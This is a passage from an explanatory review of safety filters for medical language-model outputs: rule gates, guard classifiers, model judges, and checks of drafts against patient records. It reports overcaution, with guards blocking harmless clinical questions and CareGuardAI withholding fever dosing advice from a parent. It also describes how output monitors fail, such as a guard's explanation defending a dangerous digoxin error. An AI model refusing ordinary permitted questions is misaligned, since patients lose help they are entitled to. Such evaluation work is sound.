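| Gemma 4 | 6.5% | 1.0% | 99.0% | 2.0% | 21 of 24 |
| Meditron 7B | 24.0% | 3.0% | 88.5% | 13.0% | 21 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 1.0% | 65.5% | 34.5% | 21 of 22 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.0% | 3.0% | 21.5% | 79.5% | 5 of 103 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B with recovery prompts | 65.0% | 2.5% | 51.5% | 49.5% | – |

The filter withheld one of Sonnet 4.5's 200 drafts and 97 of Qwen's, even with the recovery prompts. The pattern was the same on the hospital-records set. Sonnet's violation rate fell from 16.0% to 0.0%, with 98.5% of drafts allowed, while Qwen's rate with recovery prompts fell from 69.5% to 2.0%, with 56.0% allowed. The choice of model mattered more than the filter. Gemma 4 with no filter broke fewer rules than Qwen did with the full filter and no handoff.

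Qwen's 79.5% is oddly higher than the rate with no filter. For Qwen, Llama and Meditron, the handoff-off rate equals the strict rate to the decimal in every filtered run, and the strict rate counts each withheld draft as a violation. For these three models, the column probably measures how much the filter withheld and should not count as separate evidence of how bad the drafts were.

The researchers built the 2,935 scenarios in their larger test from 645 patient encounters at Emory University Hospital, Grady Memorial Hospital and the University of Colorado Hospital. Without a filter, Llama 3.1 70B broke a rule in 24.9% of the scenarios. With repair, the rate was 0.0% when handoff was on and 2.4% when it was off, and the filter allowed 98.0% of drafts. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B also reached 0.0% with handoff on, but the filter allowed only about 36% of its drafts.

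At the three hospitals, a filter that blocks every draft that breaks a rule should have withheld about a quarter of the 70B model's drafts, but the blocking version withheld 8.7%. The main article does not explain the difference. Something other than the filter may have differed between the runs, so the filter may account for only part of the drop from 24.9% to 2.4%. The interval around the 2.4%, from 1.9% to 3.0%, is probably too narrow, because each encounter supplied between four and five scenarios on average and scenarios about the same patient are likely to fail together.

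Wu and colleagues also trained a small statistical classifier to sort risky drafts from safe ones before repair. It scored 0.632 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, short of their target of 0.70, and it did not improve the results.

### Why a malformed card is hard to repair

The researchers attribute the gap between Sonnet's repairs and Qwen's to the type of failure. If the card is readable, the repair instruction can name a specific problem, such as a dose in an answer labelled as general education, and a capable model can usually fix it. If the card is malformed, the repair step has no valid fields to work from, and the model that just failed to write a valid card has to try again. Without a filter, Qwen produced 88 malformed cards on the synthetic set and Sonnet produced none.

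This explanation fits Qwen better than it fits Meditron, an open medical model. Meditron had no malformed cards, yet fewer than half of its repairs succeeded on the synthetic set, and only 7 of 39 succeeded on the set from hospital records. Meditron could not reliably write JSON, so the researchers used an extractor to build the cards from its answers, which partly explains why none were malformed.

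Llama 3.1 8B does not fit the preprint's broader claim that a model's success at repair predicts its violation rate without a handoff. It repaired drafts as well as Sonnet on the synthetic set but still ended with a violation rate of 34.5%, far above Meditron's 13.0%. The filter had blocked that same 34.5%, and when repair is on, only the wrong-patient rule blocks, so about a third of Llama's drafts seem to have had a patient identifier that did not match the session. A hospital would want to know whether these drafts used the wrong patient's chart or only had the identifier field filled in incorrectly, but the published counts do not separate the two.

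The recovery prompts raised Qwen's share of allowed drafts from 21.5% to 51.5%. They did little for the other models and sometimes lowered their share. Meditron's fell from 88.5% to 81.0% on the synthetic set, and Llama 70B's fell from 98.0% to 96.0%. Wu and colleagues recommend the prompts as the standard set-up, but given these results, a hospital should test them on its own model first.

Code can fix some malformed outputs without querying the model again. The mental-health filter in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* adds or removes quotation marks around the model's answers but never changes the answers themselves. Constrained decoding prevents malformed outputs by blocking, as the model writes, any next piece of text that would break the format. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested this on five small models and 14 tasks.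 The share of valid outputs rose to 100% for every model, from as low as 78.6%. Accuracy also improved, because some errors had been only in the format, such as a price written as text instead of a number.

Constrained decoding can enforce a format, but it cannot supply content. In one of Chavan's tasks, a model wrote a valid email whose body was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." *The Constraint Tax* (2026) found that a strict format moved errors into outputs that were valid but wrong, and these are errors that retries do not fix.

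Fixing the format of a safety card could make things worse. A malformed card stops the draft, but a well-formed card that lists no missing information when the eGFR is missing lets it through. A hospital that fixes the format should expect the filter to allow more drafts, and should have someone read a sample of those newly allowed.

### How much of the zero follows from the definition

With handoff on, the user sees a draft only if the filter finds no broken rule. Otherwise, the user sees a fixed message, which contains no advice that could break a rule. If the filter and the scoring apply the same rules, the violation rate must be zero however bad the model is, just as it would be if the filter withheld every draft.

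The match is not exact, since the rates on the two smaller sets were as high as 4.0%. The published figures do not fully explain the remaining violations. For Llama 8B with repair, the share of withheld drafts and the strict rate are both 34.5%, which leaves no violations among the allowed drafts, yet the rate with handoff on is 1.0%. The consistency rules may be a cause, because replacing one answer of a pair with the fixed message could create a mismatch.

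Other researchers have been more careful with results like this. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* also reports a zero but labels it "by construction". *Persona Routing* warns that its trigger for switching to a safer persona overlaps with its scoring rules, which may favor the result. *MedFailBench* uses scores from fixed rules for screening and does not compare models on them.

The definition also explains why the rate stayed at or near zero. Llama 70B's rate remained 0.0% when the researchers removed key clinical data from the scenarios, and when they added language pressing the model to defer to a clinician's authority. The smaller Llama's rate stayed at or below 1.7% after fine-tuning had damaged its cards. Because the rate can barely rise under this definition, a low value is weak evidence of robustness. The share of allowed drafts is more informative because it does change.

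HealthBench Hard, an outside benchmark of 1,000 physician-written conversations, shows the problem most clearly. Llama 8B again had 0.0% violations, although the filter allowed only 9.8% of its answers. After fine-tuning, the filter allowed 64.3%. The answers complied with the rules but were nearly useless, scoring between 0.02 and 0.07 out of 1 when a separate model graded them against the benchmark's own criteria.

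### Judging the filter by other standards

An emergency physician rated 5 of 30 allowed outputs as potentially harmful, without relying on the filter's rules. The physician saw the patient's details, the task and the final output, but not the safety card. All five outputs contained errors of clinical reasoning, which can occur even when the safety card is flawless.

The 30 outputs came from the run on the three hospitals' scenarios, where the filter allowed about 2,876 drafts. If the sample is typical, about 480 of those drafts were potentially harmful, with a 95% interval of about 210 to 970.

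The review cannot show whether the filter stopped the right drafts, because the physician saw only the fixed message in the 20 withheld cases and nobody judged the drafts it replaced. The study therefore gives neither the filter's sensitivity nor its specificity for harmful advice.

Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, tested a different set of fixed rules against an independent answer key. At the Charité hospital in Berlin, they built 48 synthetic cases, most of which also had a version with a misleading statement in one document. Six models had to write entries such as a summary of who had been told about a finding. For the answer key, three radiologists agreed in advance on what each entry could, must and must not contain. Neither the models nor the safeguards had access to the key.

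Before saving each entry, the system applied eleven rules, which checked, for example, that a cited report existed and was current. In one case, a scan showed an unexpected blood clot in the lungs, and nobody had documented telling the clinicians. The model's entry also listed a finding from the previous day's chest X-ray as "communicated", which could have suggested that someone had already told them about the clot. A rule blocked the entry because the cited report belonged to another examination. The model then removed the statement and asked for someone to tell the clinicians about the clot in person.

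Across all cases, the rules made much less difference. The share of attempts with at least one high-severity error fell from 19.4% to 16.7%. The 95% interval for the change runs from a drop of 6.1 percentage points to a rise of 0.5, so the rules may have had no effect. About two thirds of the blocks were unnecessary, counting runs in which a language model also checked the entries. The models could revise a blocked entry twice, and their success at the tasks did not fall detectably.

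The Berlin result does not refute the Duke figures, because the task and the rules were different. It shows that the benefit of fixed rules can appear modest when the scoring is independent of them. The misleading documents partly explain this. In the versions of the cases that included them, 58% of the models' erroneous statements cited the altered document. A rule that checks whether a source exists and is current will pass such a statement, because the document is real and the model has cited it correctly.

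## Filtering outputs with trained classifiers and model judges

Search patterns can find "400 mg of ibuprofen" in a draft but miss most other ways of recommending a drug. A hospital can add a classifier, which learns from examples to recognize unacceptable answers and gives each text a score, or a model judge, which is a language model that rates the text against written instructions and can state its reasons. Both can catch wording that the rules don't cover, but their mistakes are harder to predict and explain than those of a rule gate.

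### How a classifier scores a text

Training starts with texts that people or other models have labelled as acceptable or harmful. An encoder, a small language model that reads text but does not write any, converts each text into a list of numbers. BGE-Large, an open encoder with 335 million parameters, produces 1,024 of them. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds a constant and sums everything to get a total, *t*. It then converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

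score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*))

A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a total of 3 gives about 0.95.

The weights start out uninformative. For each harmful example, the training program computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the score, so a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives 2.3. For an acceptable example, it takes the negative logarithm of one minus the score. It then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this process many times. In fine-tuning, the program also adjusts the encoder. Broyde and Joshi (2026) found in *Multi-Tier Edge Triage* that fine-tuning raised BGE-Large's accuracy from 86.8% to 98.9% on 1,000 texts written for a fictional health company.

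The filter compares the score with a threshold to reach a verdict. A lower threshold catches more harmful texts but also blocks more legitimate questions and answers (over-refusal). Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba, illustrates this trade-off because it has a middle label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested its 8-billion-parameter version on public sets of user requests. The strict setting, which treats controversial requests as unsafe, flagged 94.9% of the harmful requests, and 85.8% of all its verdicts were correct. The loose setting flagged only 78.0% of the harmful requests, but more of its verdicts were correct (91.4%) because most of the requests were harmless.

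### General-purpose guards and medical words

Three general-purpose guard models established the approach. Meta's Llama Guard (2023) classifies requests and responses by hazard category. WildGuard (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, also detects refusals in responses. Google's ShieldGemma (2024) takes a written policy and a text, and scores the text by the probability it assigns to the word "Yes" when asked whether the text breaks the policy.

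Meta has since released Llama Guard 3 and 4. Among newer guards, Qwen3Guard adds a label between safe and unsafe, and GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before its verdict. Liu and colleagues compared several guards by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that is high only if a guard catches most harmful texts and most of its flags are correct. On user requests, Llama Guard 3 scored 68.8, WildGuard 77.8, GuardReasoner 81.0 and Qwen3Guard, with its loose setting, 83.7. None of the test sets was specifically clinical.

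Clinical text is difficult for these guards because "overdose", "self-harm" and "bleeding" are ordinary words in a hospital. A nurse may ask what dose of paracetamol counts as an overdose, and a discharge letter may record that a patient harmed herself. An equally serious problem is that a dangerous reply, such as the ibuprofen draft, may contain no alarming words.

Broyde and Joshi measured how much classifiers depend on telltale words. They paired harmful medical requests with harmless ones on the same topic. In one pair, hospital staff want to view a patient's history, outside the normal access rules in the harmful request and under the rules for emergency treatment in the harmless one. A harder set banned words such as "without", "fake" and "safely" from both requests in each pair. On this set, the accuracy of BGE-Large without fine-tuning fell from 88.4% to 80.1%. The accuracy of Gemini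 3.5 Flash-Lite, a Google language model given only instructions, fell from 93.6% to 89.5%.

### A benchmark of high-risk medical questions

Li, Sun and colleagues (June 2026) introduced MedHarm, a benchmark of 1,100 harmful medical questions, in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*. It has 110 questions in each of ten categories, including covert poisoning, deliberate overdose and harm to a fetus. About 40% of the questions are disguised as professional requests, for example by claiming that the answer is for a toxicology report. The researchers also took 1,000 harmless questions from a collection based on the US medical licensing exam.

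They tested guards as input filters. Each guard read only the question, and if it objected, the system returned a standard refusal and the model never received the question. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, then rated what the user received on four measures:

- The unsafe response rate is the share of responses with any unsafe medical content.
- The actionable harm rate counts only responses with concrete instructions for causing harm.
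- Refusal adequacy measures whether a refusal prevents the harm and explains itself.
- Safe helpfulness rewards useful clinical guidance that leaves out the harmful details.

On a sample of 200 questions, GPT-5-mini agreed with human reviewers 91% of the time about whether a response was unsafe.

The last column below shows safe helpfulness, out of 100, when each guard screened questions for Llama 3.1 8B:

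| Guard | Harmful questions blocked | Harmless questions blocked | Safe helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 96.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 98.6% | 7.4% | 1.3 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 98.5% | 5.3% | 1.3 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 3B (IBM) | 97.5% | 3.8% | – |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 46.0% | 0.2% | 50.8 |

Some of these figures are uncertain. The paper's appendix gives lower rates of blocked harmless questions for Llama Guard (6.4%), ShieldGemma (1.3%) and OpenAI's service (0.1%). The ShieldGemma discrepancy matters most because the model would block fewer harmless questions than Granite Guardian at 1.3% but more at 5.3%. The published counts of blocked harmful questions also imply lower rates for ShieldGemma (94.9%) and Granite Guardian (96.6%) than the table gives.

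When harmful questions are rare, even a filter that seldom blocks harmless questions can block more of them than harmful ones. Suppose the hospital portal receives 20,000 questions a month, of which 20 are harmful by MedHarm's definition. At the rates in the table, Llama Guard would block nearly all of the 20 and about 1,480 harmless questions. OpenAI's service would block about 9 harmful questions and 40 harmless ones. The harmless questions Llama Guard blocked included one about relieving respiratory distress in dying patients and one about preventing dangerous sedation in intensive care.

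Safe helpfulness collapsed because Llama Guard replaced almost all of Llama 3.1 8B's good refusals with a standard message that offered no guidance and scored zero. Without a guard, the model usually declined the dangerous part of a harmful question and directed the user to proper care. Only 1.6% of its responses were unsafe, which Llama Guard reduced to 0.1%. Llama Guard let through 1.4% of the questions, and 1.4% of the unguarded score of 96.2 is 1.3, which matches the reported score. The same calculation for OpenAI's service predicts 51.9, close to the reported 50.8.

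Safe helpfulness therefore depends heavily on the wording of the block message, which a hospital can change. A message with an emergency number, a poison-control line and a way to reach a nurse would probably score better, although Li and colleagues did not test one. It would also be more useful to someone who asks about an overdose because they have just taken one. The reported refusal adequacy of about 99.8 for systems behind Llama Guard is harder to interpret, because under the published scoring instructions a refusal without an explanation should receive only half marks.

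The share of harmful questions blocked can also overstate a guard's benefit. OpenAI's service blocked 46% of them, but the unsafe response rate of Qwen 2.5 7B fell only from 20.7% to 18.5%, and Llama's did not change. These two models apparently already refused most of the blocked questions. The service helped more with OpenBioLLM, a medical model that refused less often, reducing its unsafe response rate from 61.8% to 34.0%.

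### Judging the answer instead of the question

All four guards should let the sore-knee question through, because only the answer is dangerous. An output filter can catch a bad answer to an innocent question. Li and Zhan (2026) argue in *Safe Responses Matter* that it can also let through a good answer to an alarming question. They point out that a model may respond to a risky request with a refusal or a warning, and that an input filter discards these safe responses along with the harmful ones.

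OutGuard reads a model's internal activity as it generates a response and predicts whether the response will be harmful. Its developers tested it on general-purpose models that handle images and text, using harmless questions that sound harmful. With LLaVA 1.6, OutGuard caused refusals on 58% of these questions, compared with 74% to 100% for four existing guards. A filter that refuses more than half of such questions would still be unusable in a hospital.

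Checking the output is not enough to prevent over-refusal. ProGuard, one of the four existing guards, examines the finished response, yet it had a refusal rate of 78%. The training labels also matter. When Li and Zhan retrained another guard, LoD, with labels that described the harmfulness of the response, its refusal rate fell from 88% to 71% on LLaVA but stayed at 100% on Qwen 3.5.

OutGuard needs access to the model's internals, so a hospital that rents a closed model cannot use it. The hospital can still run an ordinary classifier on the finished text. This delays the reply until the draft is complete. The delay would be noticeable in a live chat but hardly matters for a portal message that waits for a clinician.

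### A small classifier backed by a larger model

Speed was the main concern for Broyde and Joshi, who work at Google Cloud. Sending a text to a cloud model for judgment took 0.57 seconds on average in their main test, and an assistant that works in several steps may need several checks. They proposed a cascade in which a small classifier on the hospital's own server handles the clear cases and forwards only the doubtful ones to a larger cloud model. They call this sorting of texts "triage".

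They tested the cascade on the texts for the fictional health company. Its four policies prohibited revealing a patient's identity, using language above a fifth-grade reading level, criticizing the company, and diagnosing a condition or recommending a specific drug. Half of the 1,000 texts broke exactly one policy. The fine-tuned BGE-Large classifier judged 98.9% of the texts correctly, taking 39 milliseconds for each, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite judged 99.2% correctly. MiniLM, an encoder with 22.7 million parameters, took 5 milliseconds and judged 94.4% correctly.

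BGE-Large and Gemini never misjudged the same text, but combining them helped only when the routing was right:

| Set-up | Violations missed, of 500 | Texts sent to Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| BGE-Large alone | 9 | 0% |
| Gemini alone | 7 | 100% |
| One threshold, at 0.5 | 16 | 49.3% |
| One threshold, at 0.05 | 8 | 51.7% |
| Two thresholds | 3 to 6 | 1.9% to 6.2% |

With one threshold, the classifier allows every text that scores below it and forwards the rest to Gemini. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier allows 9 violations and Gemini wrongly clears another 7 that the classifier had caught, for a total of 16 misses. With two thresholds, such as 0.1 and 0.9, the classifier allows texts below the lower one, blocks texts above the upper one and forwards only those in between, so Gemini cannot overturn the classifier's most confident blocks. Widening the middle band too far reduces this advantage,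 and the widest of the three bands misses 6 violations instead of 3.

These results probably overstate how well the cascade works. Another Gemini model wrote the 1,000 texts, clinical experts did not review all of them, and the classifier trained on texts from the same source. Enforcing these policies is also a different task from recognizing harm to a patient. In the Duke study, a learned classifier had to sort risky clinical drafts from safe ones and performed only a little better than guessing.

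Broyde and Joshi also warn that text length can inflate test scores. In ASQ-PHI, a public benchmark for detecting patient identifiers, queries with identifiers averaged 156.7 characters and those without averaged 130.1. A classifier could score well above chance just by counting characters, but in practice it would flag long messages and miss short ones. The researchers removed this clue by writing a harmless query of similar length for each query with an identifier. On the matched set, a set of fixed search patterns was still 98.5% accurate and took 0.05 milliseconds, so a hospital does not need a trained model to find most record numbers and dates.

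### Two model judges in CareGuardAI

*CareGuardAI* uses model judges to decide whether a patient may see an answer, but its first safeguard acts before the answer is written. A small model sorts the question into one of six risk categories. If the question lacks important details, CareGuardAI can ask the patient multiple-choice questions about matters such as pregnancy, symptoms and medical history. Fixed code turns the results into instructions, such as "do not prescribe", for GPT-4o-mini, the OpenAI model that writes the answer.

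Two judges, both using Llama 3.1 8B, then rate the draft from 1 to 5. The first rates clinical risk on a scale adapted from ISO 14971, where 1 is minimal and 5 is life-threatening. The second rates false or unsupported claims and faulty reasoning separately, and the system keeps the higher rating. The system releases a draft only if both judges rate it 2 or lower. Otherwise, it sends their objections to GPT-4o-mini for revision, up to three times. If the draft still fails, the patient receives a refusal with advice to see a professional. The whole process takes about 13.8 seconds per question.

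On three benchmarks, 98.7% to 99.8% of the system's answers met the standard for release. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 84.5% and 86.7% on two safety benchmarks and 60% on MedHallu, a test of medical hallucination. These rates measure the judges' approval, and no clinician rated the answers in the evaluation. Because the system revises answers until its judges approve them, it should score well with those judges even if they are wrong.

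The researchers tested the hallucination judge on true and false answers from MedHallu. By their results, given one of each, it would rate the false one as riskier about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It had the most trouble with plausible errors, which patients are also least likely to notice. On the same benchmark, the judges approved 99.5% of the full system's answers.

The clinical-risk judge seems to give nearly every answer the same rating. On the safety benchmark MedSafetyBench, the average was 2.00 and only one answer in 450 scored above 2, so almost all of them must have scored exactly 2. Because the ratings hardly vary, the hospital has little room to adjust the balance between caution and usefulness. If it lowered the limit for release to 1, the system would reject nearly everything.

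Most of the measured benefit may come from the instructions given before drafting. They reduced the share of answers with a safety violation from 19.7% to 2.8% on one benchmark, and from 57.7% to 11.3% among requests for a prescription. With the instructions in place, the system revised about 1% of answers or fewer. Without them, only 39% of answers on MedHallu met the standard, but the system made no revisions in that test, so it does not measure how much the revision loop could have repaired.

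The paper acknowledges that the system can be too cautious and refer low-risk questions to a clinician. In one example, a parent asks what to give a child with a fever of 101°F. The first draft gives doses of two drugs. The released answer names neither drug and recommends asking a professional. The system also does not read the patient's chart, so in the knee case it would have no information about the kidney disease unless the patient knew about it and mentioned it.

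### What an auditor can inspect

With a rule gate, an auditor can recompute the verdict and name the rule that produced it. With a classifier, an auditor who has the model file can check the training labels and threshold, and rerun an old draft to confirm its score, but cannot read a reason for that score from the model's millions of weights. A model judge can give a reason in words, but it may be wrong. The judge in the mental-health study marked dozens of replies as missing a crisis number when they already contained one.

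Liu and colleagues built RealGuard to combine fast verdicts with readable explanations. GuardReasoner writes several hundred words or word fragments of reasoning before each verdict and takes 792 milliseconds. RealGuard replaces this text with a few internal states, which are lists of numbers that people cannot read, and reaches a verdict in 57 milliseconds. When an auditor asks for an explanation, a second small model writes it from the conversation and the internal states in another 245 milliseconds.

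Another language model, Qwen3.5-27B, rated up to 87.73% of these explanations as acceptable, meaning that they were broadly consistent with the conversation and gave enough support for a judgment. Human reviewers checked 386 of the explanations and agreed with its ratings 94.8% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B had also condensed the reasoning texts that the explanation model was trained to imitate, so its ratings may be biased toward a style close to its own.

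This standard does not require the explanation to describe how the guard reached its verdict. Liu and colleagues also trained an explanation model that received only the conversation, without the guard's internal states, and Qwen3.5-27B rated 83.75% of its explanations as acceptable. Adding the internal states raised that rate by at most 4 percentage points. A second test measured whether a reader could work out the benchmark's label from the explanation, so it did not test whether the explanation matched the guard's own verdict.

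In one published failure, a user asks whether digoxin, a heart drug, can be fatal, and the assistant says it cannot. An overdose can kill, and the toxic dose is not far above the usual one. RealGuard labelled the reply harmless, and its explanation described the reply as factual information with no negative implications. An auditor relying on that explanation would have read a fluent defense of a dangerous error. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can be useful for review without being causally faithful, that is, without identifying what produced the verdict.

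An auditor can test an explanation by changing the input and running the guard again. Suppose the hospital's guard receives the patient's kidney result with the ibuprofen draft and allows the draft, and its explanation lists kidney function as a factor. The auditor can change the eGFR from 28 to 90, leave everything else the same and compare the scores. If the score doesn't change, the kidney result did not affect the verdict on this draft, despite the explanation. The test also works on a vendor's closed model if the vendor returns a score and lets the hospital submit altered inputs to the same version.

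## Checking an output against the patient record and its sources

A source check compares each statement in a draft with the patient's record or a document that the draft cites, rather than relying on a model judge's assessment of the draft. A statement that the sources do not support is a hallucination, even if it is true. An auditor can follow this check more easily than a classifier's score because each objection concerns one statement and includes the passages that the program compared with it.

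### The ibuprofen draft, claim by claim

Suppose the portal assistant writes a longer reply to the patient with the sore knee: "Your X-ray in May showed mild arthritis. Your recent blood tests were fine. Ibuprofen has helped you before, so take 400 mg up to three times a day."

The check starts by splitting the reply into single claims, each of which can be true or false on its own. A language model usually does this. Here it should find three claims and one instruction. "Take 400 mg" is neither true nor false, so it can't be checked, although it is the part that could hurt the patient. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), a system for checking text against health records, classes instructions as invalid for the same reason.

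Splitting can also create errors. One summary in the VeriFact study listed several tests, including a chest X-ray and a heart ultrasound, and said they showed no sign of several conditions, including an infection around the eye. The splitting model turned part of this into a claim that the heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eye, which a heart ultrasound cannot detect.

Next, the program searches the record for passages relevant to each claim. VeriFact splits the whole record into short facts, finds candidates by similar meaning and shared words, and has another model rank them. This search can find information that the assistant's original search missed. For example, a search on "recent blood tests were fine" has a good chance of returning the kidney results.

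A model judge then reads each claim with its passages and chooses a label:

| Claim | Best match in the record | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The X-ray in May showed mild arthritis | Radiology report from May: mild osteoarthritis | Supported |
| Recent blood tests were fine | eGFR of 28, three weeks ago | Contradicted |
| Ibuprofen has helped the patient before | No mention of ibuprofen | Not addressed |

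The label depends on what the search returns. If it returned only a normal blood count from the same week, the judge might label the claim about blood tests as supported. For values the hospital stores in tables, a database query is safer than a text search. *DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to translate a claim into such a query. To check whether a patient received a vasodilator, a drug that widens blood vessels, the query combines the patient's medication table with a medical knowledge table that lists vasodilators.

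Finally, the filter combines the labels into a verdict. One contradicted claim should stop the draft, however many others are supported. A percentage obscures the problem, because a summary with 29 supported claims and one dangerous error is still 97% supported. A claim that the record does not address needs a softer response, since the model may have invented it or the patient may have just reported it.

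The filter can also try to correct an answer. The system in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* compares each fact in an answer with newly retrieved passages, rewrites the false ones and checks them again, for at most three rounds. It then rewrites the whole answer using the corrected facts.

### VeriFact's agreement with clinicians

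Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on the records of 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. For each patient, they took two accounts of the hospital stay, one written by the patient's clinician and one written by Llama 3.1 70B from the notes. They split these into 13,290 statements, which were either whole sentences or short single claims. The final dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), has 13,070 statements. Three clinicians compared each statement with the notes, and the majority label became the reference. The labelling took 25 clinicians 1,618 hours in total.

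"Supported" means that the notes fully support the statement. "Not supported" covers both contradictions and partial support, and "not addressed" means that the notes do not mention the matter. On the summaries that the model wrote, the best versions of VeriFact did about as well as the clinicians:

| Unit | Agreement between clinicians | VeriFact's agreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Short single claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
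| Whole sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |

The preprint's abstract compares 92.7% with 88.5% to suggest that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician, but the two figures come from different rows. Even within a row, the comparison is biased toward VeriFact, because it is measured against a majority vote while clinicians are measured against each other. A majority vote evens out individual errors, so a single clinician would probably also agree with the majority more often than with one colleague.

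The harder cases matter most for a filter. When at least one clinician had labelled a short claim from a model-written summary "not supported", the clinicians' agreement averaged only 34.0%. A two-to-one split gives 33%, because only one of the three pairs of clinicians agrees, so the typical objection probably came from just one of the three. Most claims in these summaries plainly had support, so the high overall agreement is weak evidence of how many hallucinations VeriFact would catch.

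Small error rates also add up over a long text. One summary in the preprint splits into 30 claims. At 88.8% agreement, VeriFact would label about three of them differently from the reference. A filter that blocks a draft at the first flagged claim could therefore block many accurate drafts.

VeriFact was also poor at telling the two negative labels apart, and chose "not supported" too often. On the clinicians' own summaries, merging the two labels raised agreement by 10 to 15 percentage points, to about 79%. These summaries were harder to check because the clinicians knew things that were not in the notes, such as from talking with the patient. The same problem would arise if a clinician added such facts to a model's draft, so the hospital should run the check before the clinician edits.

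The number of facts retrieved for each claim had the largest effect on agreement. Agreement was still improving at 50 facts, the most the researchers' hardware allowed. Searching the patient's entire record also worked better than searching only the current admission. A hospital that limits its assistant to recent notes to save money, as Duke did with Scout, might still let the source check search older notes.

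### Omissions and the check from record to output

Suppose the filter sends the knee draft back for repair, and the model deletes the sentence about blood tests and the remark about earlier use of ibuprofen. The claim about the X-ray still has support, and the instruction to take ibuprofen contains no factual claim to check, so the new draft passes with that instruction in it.

The draft now omits the patient's eGFR. A check that starts from the draft cannot find this omission, because it searches only for what the draft mentions. The reverse check starts from the record, lists the facts that the reply should take into account, and looks for each one in the draft. For this patient, the list would include the eGFR of 28, and the filter would escalate because the draft does not mention it.

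Omissions may well be more common than hallucinations. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from 18 set-ups of a system that writes clinical notes. The hallucination rate was 1.47% and the omission rate was 3.45%. The paper also includes a safety framework that grades the harm each error could do. All seven authors are affiliated with Tortus AI, the London company that developed the system.

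According to Respan, a software vendor, the study rated 44% of the hallucinations as major and found the worst problems in the "plan" section, which covers what should happen next. On those figures, about 191 sentences contained a hallucination, and about 84 of these were major, or one in every 155 sentences overall. If a typical note has 30 sentences, roughly one note in five would contain a major hallucination, even though only 1.47% of sentences contain any hallucination.

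Other tasks produce much higher rates. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke care, models working alone had an average hallucination rate of 33.6% and an omission rate of 38.5%. Dividing the work among several cooperating models lowered these to 20.6% and 24.5%. These studies probably count errors differently. But the knee reply is closer to treatment advice than to a consultation note, so a hospital should not expect the lowest rates for it.

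The difficult part of the reverse check is choosing which facts to look for. A chart may contain thousands, and few belong in a reply about a knee. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, clinicians wrote the key facts for each case, and several language models voted on whether a summary included them. The models' votes agreed closely with the majority of seven physicians (kappa 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single expert). This works well for testing, but clinicians don't have time to write such a list for every portal message.

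A hospital can instead write one list for each type of problem. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a system that does this for heart failure, filling in a fixed set of items and linking key details to their source documents. In a small pilot, physicians who relied on the summaries often reviewed charts faster without losing accuracy. For replies that recommend a painkiller, the list might include kidney function, blood thinners, past stomach ulcers, heart failure and pregnancy.

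*OmitEHR* (2026) trains a model on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use, to predict which sentences in the notes a clinician would carry over. The system then flags highly ranked sentences that a new summary does not cover. On 25 admissions, at least one of two clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 important omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 for a method that used a language model throughout. Checking each summary took 18 to 20 seconds and cost between $0.03 and $0.13. A system trained this way will probably also learn clinicians' habits, including any tendency to leave out something important.

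Model judges perform badly when asked whether anything is missing. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), rewording the question, taking a vote and searching for better prompts did not make the judges usable for this task, and more reasoning helped only partly. The judges did better when a program first listed the facts in the consultation and then asked whether each one was in the note. An automatic optimizer developed a single prompt that used the same idea and detected more of the faulty notes at about a tenth of the cost.

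Both methods failed when a fact missing from one part of the note appeared elsewhere in it. For example, a note might leave warfarin off the medication list but mention "blood thinners" in the patient's history. The consultations were acted, simulated or invented, so performance on real ones could differ.

### Three guardrails for drug-safety reports

Checks can also be much simpler than VeriFact. *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (2024) describes three checks that Hakim, Painter and colleagues built for reports of suspected side effects at the drug company GSK. A journal version, *The need for guardrails with large language models in pharmacovigilance*, followed in 2025. To turn Japanese reports into English narratives for safety staff, the researchers fine-tuned mt5-xl, an open multilingual model, on 131,037 reports in four languages,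 58,855 of them Japanese.

The translations contained many errors for the guardrails to catch. Drug-safety experts reviewed 210 of them and found a wrong drug name or wrong drug information in 127, and a wrong or missing side effect or outcome in 149. They judged only 73 clinically accurate.

One guardrail gives each document an uncertainty score before translation. It converts the document into a list of numbers and measures the distance to the most similar reports in the training data. A document far from all of them is probably not a side-effect report. The test set contained 80 real reports and 25 texts that did not belong, including 14 Wikipedia articles and 7 fake case reports. A text that did not belong scored as more unusual than a genuine report about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The score does not help detect errors in the model's translation of a genuine report.

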